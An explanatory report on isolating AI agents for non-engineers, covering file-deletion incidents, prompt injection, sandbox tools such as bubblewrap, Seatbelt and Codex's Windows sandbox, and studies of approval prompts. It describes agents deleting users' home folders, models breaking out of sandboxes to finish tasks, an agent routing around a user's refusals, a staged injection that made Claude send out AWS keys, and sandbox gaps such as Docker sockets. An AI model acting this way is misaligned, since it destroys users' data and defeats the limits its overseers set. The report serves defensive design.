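# Making AI agent isolation usable for people who are not engineers

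## What isolation does and who now needs it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or editing files, to finish a task. Isolation means any technical limit, enforced outside the model, on which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Software engineers were the first heavy users of agents, and the tools that isolate an agent on a personal computer are still designed for engineers. Many people who now run agents have no engineering training.

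In July 2026, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, several users reported that the model had deleted files on their computers. The technology investor Matt Shumer said it had removed almost everything on a Mac, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files*. On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said that most of the losses happened when people ran Codex in "full access mode" with its sandbox off. His statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, explained that the model tried to point $HOME, the system's name for a user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

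No attacker was involved in the deletion, and the agent needed no special permission. When a person starts a program, the operating system normally lets it open, change or delete whatever that person can, and use the same network connection. A word processor starts with much the same powers, but its programmers decided in advance what each button does, whereas nobody decides in advance which command an agent will run next. OpenAI said that such deletions were extremely rare and had occurred "in a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much one mistake can destroy than of how often agents make one.

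### How an agent acts

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and applies any rules on those actions. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness, and so is Codex.

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the page numbers in some old lecture notes. The harness sends the model this request and a list of available tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model responds with a proposed action, perhaps listing the contents of a folder. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model can then propose opening one of the listed files, then editing it, then checking the edit. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another action. A long task can take hundreds of turns, most of which the user never looks at.

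Developers can add safeguards at two points in this loop. They can train and instruct the model to propose fewer harmful actions, or they can limit what happens when the harness carries an action out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, divides the risk similarly, into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage, which isolation limits, has grown because people keep giving agents more access.

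### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the dangers by origin: the user, the model and outside attackers.

Users cause harm mostly through carelessness, for instance by telling an agent to bypass a check that annoys them or to run a destructive command they do not understand. Someone can also trick them into causing harm by sending a helpful-looking message that contains a request to paste into the agent.

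The Codex users encountered a model that made a mistake. Greater capability does not simply remove this problem. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions, and that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to complete their task. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a related problem. The model may look for an alternative and take a destructive action when it should have asked the user, and instructions to be especially persistent make this worse, as The Decoder notes.

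Outside attackers can use ordinary hacking methods against the harness, but agents have also given them a newer one, called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email attachment or a shared document, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request and the document's contents as text in the same stream, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry the user's authority. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the manual for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, warns that even content from a service the user has authorised can contain such instructions.

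Training makes agents much more resistant to prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic measured a success rate of about 0.1% for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier 2026 models. When the attacker could adapt and try 100 times, the rate rose to 5 or 6%. The higher rate seems more relevant for a person whose agent browses all day, because an attacker who plants text on a public web page can try as often as they like. Isolation works the same way regardless of what prompts a harmful action. For example, an agent cannot leak a password that never enters the space where it works.

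### Why files and network both need limits

Anthropic tested a theft of this kind on one of its own employees in February 2026. A researcher on the company's security team sent the employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague, with a block of instructions to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine set-up steps, the instructions told the agent to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep a user's access keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran them. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times. That rate applies to a single well-made prompt and is weak evidence about attacks in general. The reason for the failure applies more widely, because Anthropic's safeguards in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the request.

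The theft has two steps, reading the file and sending its contents away, and a barrier at either step would have stopped it. An agent still needs both barriers, because each one alone allows other harms.

An agent with no network connection but full access to the disk can still delete the home folder. It can copy a secret into a document that the user later shares, or alter a settings file so that a program outside the sandbox does damage later. An agent confined to one folder but free to use the network can send out everything in that folder, which may be the user's most confidential material. It can also act on outside services, even when nobody is trying to steal data. Examples from Visual Studio Code include an agent that triggers a financial transaction or changes settings on a company's servers, neither of which the user can undo by restoring files.

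Few tasks can be done without any network access, so the usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of the addresses that isolated programs may contact. Turning on isolation does not always turn on an allowlist. In Visual Studio Code, for example, the sandbox does not block outgoing connections until the user configures the network separately.

### The forms of isolation

The common forms of isolation differ in how much the agent still shares with the computer the user wants to protect. They appear here from weakest to strongest.

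A process sandbox uses the operating system to confine a program and any other programs it starts. Bubblewrap does this on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and Claude Code uses both. Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection. The kernel applies stricter rules to programs inside the sandbox, so a forbidden file is unreadable or appears not to exist. This is fast and doesn't require a second copy of anything. But the confined program still deals directly with the same kernel as everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that kernel may let it out. A sandbox can also cover less than users expect. The one in Visual Studio Code applies to the commands an agent runs, but not to the editor's built-in tools for changing files, which depend on separate permission checks.

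A container is a packaged environment with its own files and programs. It doesn't include the user's documents unless someone attaches them. It normally shares the host computer's kernel, so a program could escape through a kernel flaw. Some operators add a layer to reduce that risk. For example, when Claude runs code for claude.ai users, Anthropic uses containers with gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests before they reach the real kernel.

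A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that gained total control of the VM would still have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. The drawbacks are a slower start and the use of some of the host's memory. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a VM.

A remote machine is a computer elsewhere, usually in a cloud provider's data centre. The agent cannot reach the user's disk, and the most it can destroy on the remote machine is what the user uploaded. Anthropic says that in its claude.ai containers, which are remote and last for only one session, the potential damage is minimal but the ceiling on what Claude can do is also low, because it cannot reach the user's own files. A remote agent with the user's email login can still delete the user's email.

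This ranking assumes sensible settings, which often matter more than the form of isolation. A VM with write access to the whole home folder does not protect that folder, while a modest process sandbox that allows changes only in one project folder would have prevented the July deletions. According to Visual Studio Code, the access that software development containers have to the host and the network also depends on their configuration.

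None of these forms of isolation protects the workspace either, which is the folder the agent has permission to change. An agent needs that permission to edit files, but it also allows the agent to ruin them. The remedy is a backup stored where the agent cannot reach it.

### Isolation and approval

Most harnesses also have approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. People easily confuse approval with sandboxing because both appear in the settings as "permissions". In Visual Studio Code, approval determines whether an action may run without confirmation, while sandboxing determines which resources a program can access once it is running.

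When a user approves a script called, say, "convert documents", the prompt displays the script's name but may not display the forty files the script then opens or the second program it starts. A sandbox applies to all of that, and to actions the harness approved automatically. But it doesn't separate good edits from terrible ones inside the workspace, which an attentive person can sometimes do.

Claude Code originally relied on user approval alone. It could read files freely but asked before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic defends this starting point on the grounds that the average user was a developer who could read commands and knew what the dangerous ones did. That defence is reasonable for those users, but it doesn't apply to people without that knowledge.

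### The people who are not engineers

The largest such group is probably office workers. In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from a person's files and connected apps and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The company offered it first in its Mac and Windows apps, to users on every tier, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This makes an agent available to people who have never installed a programming tool.

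One of the better-known losses of 2026 began in early November, when William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. By the time he came back, Claude had deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Baude recovered everything through Dropbox. It is hard to say whether isolation would have helped, because nobody has disclosed which Claude model or interface was involved (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). If the old notes and the syllabus were in the folder that Baude had opened to the agent, most sandboxes would have permitted the deletion, but limiting the agent to the old notes would have saved the syllabus.

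Hobbyists are a second group. Many of them run open-source agents such as OpenClaw. A user installs OpenClaw on their own computer and can authorise it to read files, change documents and execute system commands, according to Sina's Chinese-language account of the Baude case, *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). The computer's owner decides how much access the agent gets, often without support from a company or IT department.

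People who run agents to evaluate them also need isolation, because their work exposes them to unusual risks. They include journalists, policy staff, auditors, and experts in fields such as medicine or law who try out a tool before others depend on it. An auditor testing whether an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection has to let it read a malicious prompt. A journalist comparing five new agents installs unfamiliar programs, perhaps on the laptop that holds confidential interviews. These people may know a great deal about AI without knowing how to set up a container.

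### What the tools take for granted

Isolation tools assume that their user can install system software, write a policy and read a shell command.

Installation may require administrator rights, a package from the command line, or turning on a setting that the computer's maker disabled. An employee with a locked-down office laptop may be unable to do it, regardless of skill.

An isolation policy lists the folders that an agent may read or change and the addresses it may contact. To write one, a person has to predict what a task will need before the agent starts it, and know where sensitive information is stored. Few people outside engineering know which hidden folder on their computer contains saved access keys.

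Approval prompts also depend on the user being able to read shell commands, the typed instructions by which an agent does much of its work. In December, Willison (2025) posted the command with which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first part, `rm -rf`, means "remove these folders and everything in them, without asking". The first three targets are ordinary project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder. Somebody who knows the notation can catch this if they read to the end of the line, but to anyone else `~/` looks like punctuation.

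Other commands are harder to judge because the danger depends on information that isn't in the text. Anthropic gives `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as an example of a command an office worker should not have to judge. It deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. That is routine cleanup in a scratch folder, but elsewhere it could remove files that another program is still using. The command identifies the starting folder only by a full stop, which stands for whichever folder is current.

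## How a bubblewrap-style sandbox works and what it asks of the user

With a process sandbox, the user doesn't have to judge such commands one at a time, but somebody has to set the sandbox's limits first. On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap to enforce those limits. Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, the manual for the `bwrap` command, describes bubblewrap as a low-level tool that people are unlikely to run directly. A harness normally runs it for them, but looking at the command is the quickest way to see how much a person has to know to write a sandbox policy.

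### How bubblewrap confines a program

Bubblewrap first gives the program an empty file system that exists only in memory and vanishes when the last program inside it exits. It then attaches folders from the real disk, following instructions from the person or harness that runs it. Each attachment, called a bind mount, makes a real folder appear at a chosen place inside the sandbox, either read-only or writable. An edit in a writable folder changes the user's actual file, not a copy. The program cannot open or delete a folder that nobody attached, because that folder has no path inside the sandbox.

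Linux calls this kind of private view a namespace, and it offers namespaces for other resources too. A program with its own process namespace cannot see or stop the user's other programs. A program in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside world.

A further layer limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, a program can make. A Linux feature called seccomp lets the kernel refuse some of them. Bubblewrap doesn't include a seccomp filter, so the caller has to compile one and pass it in. Without a filter, a program may be able to escape the sandbox through Unix sockets, which look like files but often serve as a way for programs on the same machine to communicate without using the network. Anthropic warns that a program that can reach the socket of Docker, a widely used container system, effectively has access to the whole host. Claude Code has an optional seccomp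 filter that blocks Unix sockets.

Every program started inside the sandbox inherits these restrictions, so an agent can't get around them by writing a script and running it. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to the user's command-line start-up files and to Claude Code's own settings, even inside the workspace, because programs outside the sandbox load those files later.

### A worked command

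Suppose a user wants to let an agent's commands change one folder of lecture notes. The rest of the system should be read-only, the SSH keys (files that log the user in to other computers) should be invisible, and there should be no network. This command does it:

```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --dev /dev \
  --proc /proc \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
  --tmpfs ~/.ssh \
  --bind ~/lecture-notes ~/lecture-notes \
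  --unshare-pid \
  --unshare-net \
  --new-session \
  bash
```

The last word, `bash`, opens a command line, and the limits apply to everything that starts from it.

| Flag | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| `--ro-bind / /` | Attaches the whole disk, read-only | The sandbox has no programs in it, so `bash` cannot start |
| `--dev /dev` | Adds a basic set of device files | Many ordinary programs fail, because they cannot use devices such as `/dev/null` |
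| `--proc /proc` | Adds a fresh listing of running programs | The host's listing stays visible |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Adds an empty scratch folder | Programs that need temporary files fail |
| `--tmpfs ~/.ssh` | Covers the SSH keys with an empty folder | Any program inside can read the keys |
| `--bind` with the notes folder | Makes that folder writable | The agent can read the notes but not edit them |
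| `--unshare-pid` | Creates a process namespace | Programs inside can see and stop the user's other programs |
| `--unshare-net` | Creates a network namespace | Programs inside can use the whole network |
| `--new-session` | Disconnects the sandbox from the terminal | A program can type commands into the terminal, where they run outside the sandbox |

A user can look up each flag, but only after working out what to look for. They need to know that SSH keys are in a hidden folder called `.ssh`, that programs need a folder for temporary files, and that a program can send keystrokes to the window it runs in.

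The order of the file options also matters, because bubblewrap applies them in sequence. If the user moves `--tmpfs ~/.ssh` to the first line, the next line attaches the whole disk on top of it and the keys become readable again. The agent still works normally, so nothing looks wrong. The same is true if the user types `--bind / /` instead of `--ro-bind / /`, which makes the entire disk writable. Users usually soon find out when a sandbox is too strict, because some program stops working, but a sandbox that is too loose often has no symptoms.

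Even the correct version hides only one folder of secrets and leaves the rest of the home folder readable, including any saved Amazon access keys. It also has no seccomp filter, so if the user's account can control Docker, a program in the sandbox can probably use Docker to change files outside the sandbox. A safer policy would attach only the folders that a task needs. bubblewrap's *README.md* has a short sample of this kind, which attaches the system's programs but not the home folder, though its developers call it incomplete.

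### How network traffic gets out

Many tasks need some network access, for example to download a package. A harness also has to contact its model, so it couldn't run inside the sandbox above. Claude Code and a proxy both run outside the sandbox. The proxy is a program that makes connections for other programs and can refuse their requests.

A command inside the sandbox has no direct network access, so it sends its requests to the proxy. It gets the proxy's address from environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. On Linux, the request reaches the proxy through a Unix socket, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. The proxy checks the requested site's name against the allowlist, then makes or refuses the connection. The allowlist starts empty, and in the ordinary modes Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new address.

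A program that ignores the variables still can't bypass the proxy, because the network namespace leaves it no other route. This also breaks some harmless software. Anthropic notes that most database drivers and plain `ssh` cannot connect from inside the sandbox, even to an address on the allowlist.

By default, the proxy checks only the name of the destination and doesn't decrypt the traffic. If a user allows github.com so that an agent can download code, the agent may also be able to upload the user's files there. An attacker might also use an allowed name to hide a connection to a forbidden destination.

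### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS includes its own process sandbox, Seatbelt, so Mac users don't have to install one. Seatbelt doesn't build a new file system. The program sees the ordinary disk, and the kernel checks each operation against a policy that the harness has generated. For network traffic, Claude Code's policy blocks almost every connection except the one to the proxy.

The two systems can therefore enforce the same rule differently. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that can confine any other program, blocks writes to certain risky files inside a project. On a Mac it checks each write as it happens, so the rule also covers projects the agent creates during a session. On Linux it lists the protected files at launch and doesn't cover anything the session creates later. Anthropic advises Linux users to review those files after leaving an agent unattended.

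Problems also differ between Linux and Mac. With Claude Code's sandbox on, Git can fetch code over SSH on Linux once the user allows the address, but not on a Mac. A newcomer who searches for help may find a fix that works only on the other system.

### Setting it up

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. On a Mac, the user turns it on by typing `/sandbox` and choosing a mode. On Linux and WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows, the user first has to install two packages, bubblewrap and socat. Socat relays traffic to the proxy. According to Anthropic, the command on Ubuntu is `sudo apt-get install bubblewrap socat`, which requires administrator rights. The user then has to restart Claude Code, because it checks for the packages only at startup.

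Ubuntu 24.04 and later also have a default security policy, in AppArmor, that prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic tells users to check a kernel setting and, if its value is 1, to write an exception for bubblewrap in a system folder and reload AppArmor. A newcomer therefore has to relax one security feature to turn on another, and has little way to judge whether that is worthwhile.

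Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* shows how much work a careful installation can take. Magpie is an open-source framework, and some projects that use it handle reports of security flaws that are not yet public. Its developers recommend bubblewrap 0.13.1, released on 14 October 2026, but most Linux distributions don't supply it yet. Ubuntu 24.04 supplies 0.9.0. The user has to compile the newer version or accept the older one, then copy a long settings file, install several scripts, and check that the sandbox blocks what it should. Magpie also has guided set-up procedures in which the agent does most of this, but the user still has to approve changes to the system.

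Someone cautious enough to run the agent in a container may find that the sandbox doesn't work there. In a container without special privileges, bubblewrap cannot create the fresh `/proc` from the worked example, and commands fail with an error such as "Can't mount proc on /newroot/proc". A setting called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` fixes this, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the sandbox and is suitable only if the container already provides enough isolation. It isn't clear from the error message that the user will have to judge whether the container does.

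Other messages don't mention the sandbox at all. When the kernel refuses a request, the program that made it usually prints the same error as for an ordinary fault. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* collects examples:

- A blocked connection to Docker produces the question "Is the docker daemon running?"
- A test that needs a local network port may report that the address is already in use.
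- A program that signs a user's work may report a missing private key when the key is there but the sandbox has blocked the program that holds it.
- Podman, an alternative to Docker, shows an empty list of virtual machines even while one is running.

In Claude Code, a blocked program may report that it could not resolve a host name, which most people would take for a broken internet connection. When the proxy refuses a connection, Claude Code adds the name of the blocked site to the result the model receives. Magpie has a script that recognises known errors and points to the matching entry in its catalogue. Both features help an agent or an engineer find the cause, but fixing it usually means editing a settings file.

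### What the sandbox leaves out

A working sandbox can still leave much of the agent outside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, much as in Visual Studio Code. Local MCP servers, which are connectors that run on the user's computer and link the agent to other software and services, have the user's full access. So do hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a session.

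If a journalist adds a folder of confidential interviews to the list of places the sandbox isn't allowed to read, shell commands can no longer open the interviews. Claude's own reading tool still can, because it doesn't use that list. A permission rule against reading the folder would cover both, but it belongs in another part of the settings and uses a different notation for file paths.

The defaults for shell commands are also looser than many people might assume. Commands can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, but they can read almost all of the disk, and Claude Code has no built-in list of password and key files to protect. In the theft that Anthropic staged on its own employee, this sandbox would not have stopped a shell command from reading the Amazon keys. The proxy could have stopped the command from sending them if nobody had approved the unfamiliar address.

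A user can put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or the sandbox runtime. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work. The runtime is the lightest of the three, but the user has to write a settings file that allows access to the project folder, Claude Code's configuration and temporary folders, and the addresses of the model and the sign-in service.

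### Policies that fail without notice

Users and administrators write these policies in text files with strict punctuation, and an error doesn't always stop the agent. In September 2026 GitHub released a checker for the settings companies use to control its Copilot agent. GitHub explained that malformed files "can prevent policies from being enforced", according to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, an article by Convective, a consultancy that sells help with such systems. An administrator could open a malformed file and see all the right rules while the agents ran without them.

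Anthropic's runtime is stricter and won't start if its settings file is invalid. If the default file is missing, perhaps because the user misspelled its name, the runtime starts with tight built-in limits and no network. Falling back to tight limits is the safer way to fail, but Anthropic warns users not to treat a start without errors as proof that their settings loaded.

If bubblewrap is missing, or the computer runs Windows without WSL2, Claude Code cannot start its built-in sandbox and by default runs commands without it. The version that Anthropic documented in May 2026 displayed a warning first, then continued the session. Users who know about the `failIfUnavailable` setting can make Claude Code exit instead.

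Valid settings can also fail to protect what the user meant to protect. Claude Code users can hide a password inside a larger file by supplying a pattern that identifies it. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file, including the password.

The most reliable way to check that the sandbox works is to attempt something it forbids. Anthropic suggests having Claude try to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. The user has to ask Claude to do this, because commands users type into Claude Code themselves usually run outside the sandbox, where the attempt would succeed whether or not the sandbox works.

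### Building a sandbox for Windows

Windows had no equivalent of bubblewrap or Seatbelt that suited Codex. The engineer David Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access. OpenAI considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all.

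AppContainer, Windows' own process sandbox, was a poor fit for Codex because it suits an application whose programmers know in advance what access the application will need. Codex might run Git, Python or any other program a task requires.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable VM with a fresh desktop. Its isolation is strong, but Codex has to work on the user's real files with the user's own tools, and a fresh desktop has neither. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox, which rules it out on many personal computers.

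Integrity labels assign levels of trust to programs and files. A program at the low level cannot change files at the normal, medium level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and given the workspace the same label, but any other program at that level could then have changed the workspace too.

OpenAI built a sandbox from smaller parts. Windows gives each user and group a security identifier, and each folder lists the identifiers that may change it. OpenAI created an extra identifier that belonged to no real user and gave it permission to change the workspace. It then ran commands in a mode where Windows checks every write twice. The user must have permission, and so must at least one identifier on a short list that includes the new one.

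That short list also includes Everyone, a built-in Windows group, so a folder that Everyone may change passes both checks even if it is outside the workspace. Codex warns users about such folders, and OpenAI's user guide, *Windows*, tells them to correct the permissions or ask their IT team for help.

OpenAI wanted this first version to work without administrator rights, which are generally needed to set up Windows Firewall rules, so it could not reliably block the network. Instead, OpenAI set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of the SSH programs where Windows would find them before the real ones. This stopped many common tools from connecting, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Claude Code uses similar variables on Linux, where the network namespace blocks any program that ignores them. OpenAI's first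 Windows version had no equivalent block, and Wiesen calls its protection "advisory".

Even with administrator rights, a firewall rule could not have selected programs by the extra identifier. A rule for the user's account would have applied to everything else the user ran, and a rule for Python would have blocked Python everywhere. So the final version runs commands under separate Windows accounts. Setup creates one account that the firewall blocks from the network and another that it does not restrict. Setup needs an administrator's approval to create the accounts and the firewall rules. It also has to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files, because Windows users cannot normally read each other's profile folders.

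This setup may take only one administrator prompt on a home computer, but it may be impossible on a company laptop. It fails if the user declines the prompt or if company policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes, and Codex then switches to the first version, which has weaker network protection. Sometimes setup appears to succeed but commands fail with "error 1385", which means Windows won't let the new accounts log on. OpenAI again recommends asking the IT team, which a hobbyist or freelancer doesn't have.

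### How well people write policies

Ready-made policies save users from writing rules from scratch, but users still have to adjust them. The closest evidence on how well people do this predates AI agents. Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, recruited 46 people, mainly IT students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. The 39 who finished used three Linux tools in random order, with a demonstration and up to about an hour for each.

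They had to confine the Opera web browser while still letting it browse, chat and download files. They also had to confine a Tetris-like game that the researchers had altered to imitate malicious software.

Two of the tools, SELinux and AppArmor, were already widely used. SELinux users started in a graphical tool but then had to generate rules on the command line, edit a file by hand and load the result. AppArmor users ran the program while the tool recorded its actions, then allowed or denied each one. One of the researchers had created the third, FBAC-LSM. It analysed the program, suggested what kind it was, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and turned the user's choice into detailed rules.

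| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser had a policy in force | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Browser had a policy in force and still ran | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Game had a policy in force | 2 of 9 (22%) | 27 of 38 (71%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Game could still read the system's password file | 9 of 9 (100%) | 28 of 38 (74%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
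| Average usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

The second row is probably the fairest measure, because few people would keep a policy that stops their browser from working. For the password file, the paper's text compares 74% with 6%, which exaggerates the gap because the 74% counts everyone and the 6% counts only people with a policy in force.

Ten AppArmor users wrote a policy for the browser but left it in a mode that doesn't block anything, most likely without realising. FBAC-LSM enforced each new policy by default and displayed the status in its main window.

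FBAC-LSM was also easier because its questions were about things participants knew. They could say whether a program was a game, but few could say whether a game should have access to a particular system file. Some AppArmor users clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Security professionals and system administrators were among those who missed the game's malicious behaviour. In a later analysis, *Towards usable application-oriented access controls*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne proposed changes to all three tools, including their own.

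The SELinux results for the game are weak because a conflict with an existing rule spoiled that task for 22 people. A mistake in FBAC-LSM's "Web Browser" description let Opera read private Firefox data on 38 of 39 computers. Participants could hardly have noticed the mistake, but the developers could correct it once for everybody.

None of these participants was confining an agent. A label such as "Web Browser" works because a browser needs similar access every day. An agent might edit lecture notes in the morning and book travel in the afternoon, so people using a similar tool would have to describe each task, and the experiment doesn't show whether they could do that well. The researchers also told participants to confine the programs, so we don't know how many people would do it on their own. The AppArmor results are more relevant, because agents also ask people to approve access to files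 and addresses they may not recognise. Most of these participants rated their computer skills as above average, so office workers would probably do worse.

Experience with a sandboxing tool doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers who had used seccomp an hour to confine a simple 115-line program. Each developer chose a different set of system calls, though the researchers had expected similar solutions. One never got a filter working. Two others allowed 15 calls that the program didn't need, including one that starts other programs, because they trusted a recording of everything the program did while starting up. One of these two had ChatGPT write the filter from the recording, and took longer than anyone else who finished. That developer's first filter failed when the program's log file grew large enough to need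 renaming, which had not happened during the recording. Seven people are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

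## What approval prompts can and cannot do

Approval prompts spare people the work of writing a policy and predicting what a task will need. They are also common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found them in 15 of the 21 agent systems it reviewed, which were in use as of April 2026.

Prompts have an advantage over fixed rules because the user knows things about the task that no rule contains. For example, whether an agent should delete some old drafts may depend on a plan the user never typed. Wang and colleagues argue that for this reason no model, however capable, can replace the user as the authority on what the user wants. That seems right, but a prompt has this advantage only if the user's answer reflects what they know.

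### What a useful answer requires

An approval prompt can protect users only if they notice it, understand it, know enough about the situation to judge the action, and have a real alternative to clicking "allow". *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) uses a similar model from research on warnings, in which a warning must get a person's attention, then make sense, then seem believable and worth acting on. If it fails at any step, the later steps don't matter.

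Suppose an office worker has asked an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent requests permission to run the command that Anthropic thinks such a worker shouldn't have to judge:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The worker will notice the prompt, because the agent waits for an answer, but will find it harder to notice that this prompt differs from the previous thirty. Many of those probably contained commands that only searched for or read files, and some may also have started with `find`.

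Understanding the command is harder still. The command deletes files with `rm`, which appears near the end, after `-exec`, an option that tells `find` to run another command on every file it finds. Someone who recognised only the English words, starting with `find`, would reasonably conclude that the agent was looking for temporary files.

A plain-language translation would solve that problem, but the worker would still not know which folder the command starts in or whether another program needs the files. Unlike an engineer, the worker may not know to check these things.

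The engineer can also take the better option of running only the first part, `find . -name "*.tmp"`, which lists the files without deleting any. The worker can only allow the command or refuse it. Refusing leaves the laptop full, and although it feels safe, it may not stop the agent from trying something similar. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex. After a while Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route complied with the refusals. The button doesn't distinguish between a refusal that means "don't run this command" and one that means "don't delete anything".

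### Older evidence from phones and browsers

Researchers studied how people respond to permission requests and security warnings long before agents existed. In 2011, Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements on phones, and observed 25 others as they chose and installed apps in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

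In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. The survey asked what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only 3% of respondents answered all three questions correctly. The laboratory participants did better, with 24% showing a competent if imperfect understanding. One in five could describe a specific time permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

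Most people therefore failed to notice or understand the permissions, so they never got as far as judging them. The researchers saw some hope in the informed minority, who could warn everyone else through app reviews. This works for apps because everyone who installs an app sees the same permissions. An agent writes its commands for one user's task, so there is usually no earlier user who could have reviewed them.

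The evidence on browser warnings is more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 paper by Akhawe and Felt, studied more than 25 million security warnings recorded by Firefox and Chrome during normal browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), and past a quarter of Chrome's. They more often continued past SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot establish a trustworthy encrypted connection to a site. The rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

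These results suggest that many people heed warnings, contrary to the popular view that nobody does. Wang and colleagues repeat a version of that view when they write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, but even Chrome's figure is well below that. The gap between the browsers also suggests that design matters, although the two may have had different users. The security company Bitdefender linked the good results to redesigned warnings, such as the full-page ones that replaced small phishing alerts in toolbars. Wang and colleagues also describe a later redesign of SSL warnings, with simpler language and fewer interruptions, that greatly improved people's responses.

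A full-page browser warning avoids most of the problems with the `find` command. It is hard to miss, it appears only when the browser detects something suspicious, and the user has an obvious alternative, which is to leave the site. An approval prompt often appears for routine actions, with no indication of whether the current one is dangerous. The browser study is good evidence that a rare, clear warning can work, but most approval prompts are neither rare nor clear.

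Rarity matters because of habituation, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it appears. In a brain-imaging experiment that Anderson, Vance and colleagues published in 2015, activity in the brain's visual regions dropped sharply the second time participants saw a warning, and kept falling with further repetition. In 2018 they reported a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller when the warnings changed their appearance.

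If attention falls after a single repetition, telling people to concentrate harder probably won't help much. Varying the look of approval prompts might keep people looking at them, but it wouldn't help anyone understand a command option like `-exec`.

### What a 93% approval rate means

With agents, the corresponding problem is approval fatigue, in which people answer approval prompts less carefully as the prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported the most often quoted figure for it, that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

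Neither figure shows that people approve carelessly, because both careful and careless users would approve most requests when nearly all of them are harmless. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a user who judged every request perfectly would approve 99% of them. A user who paid no attention and refused 3% at random would approve 97%, but would catch only 3% of the harmful ones. Telling these users apart requires measuring the share of harmful requests they approve.

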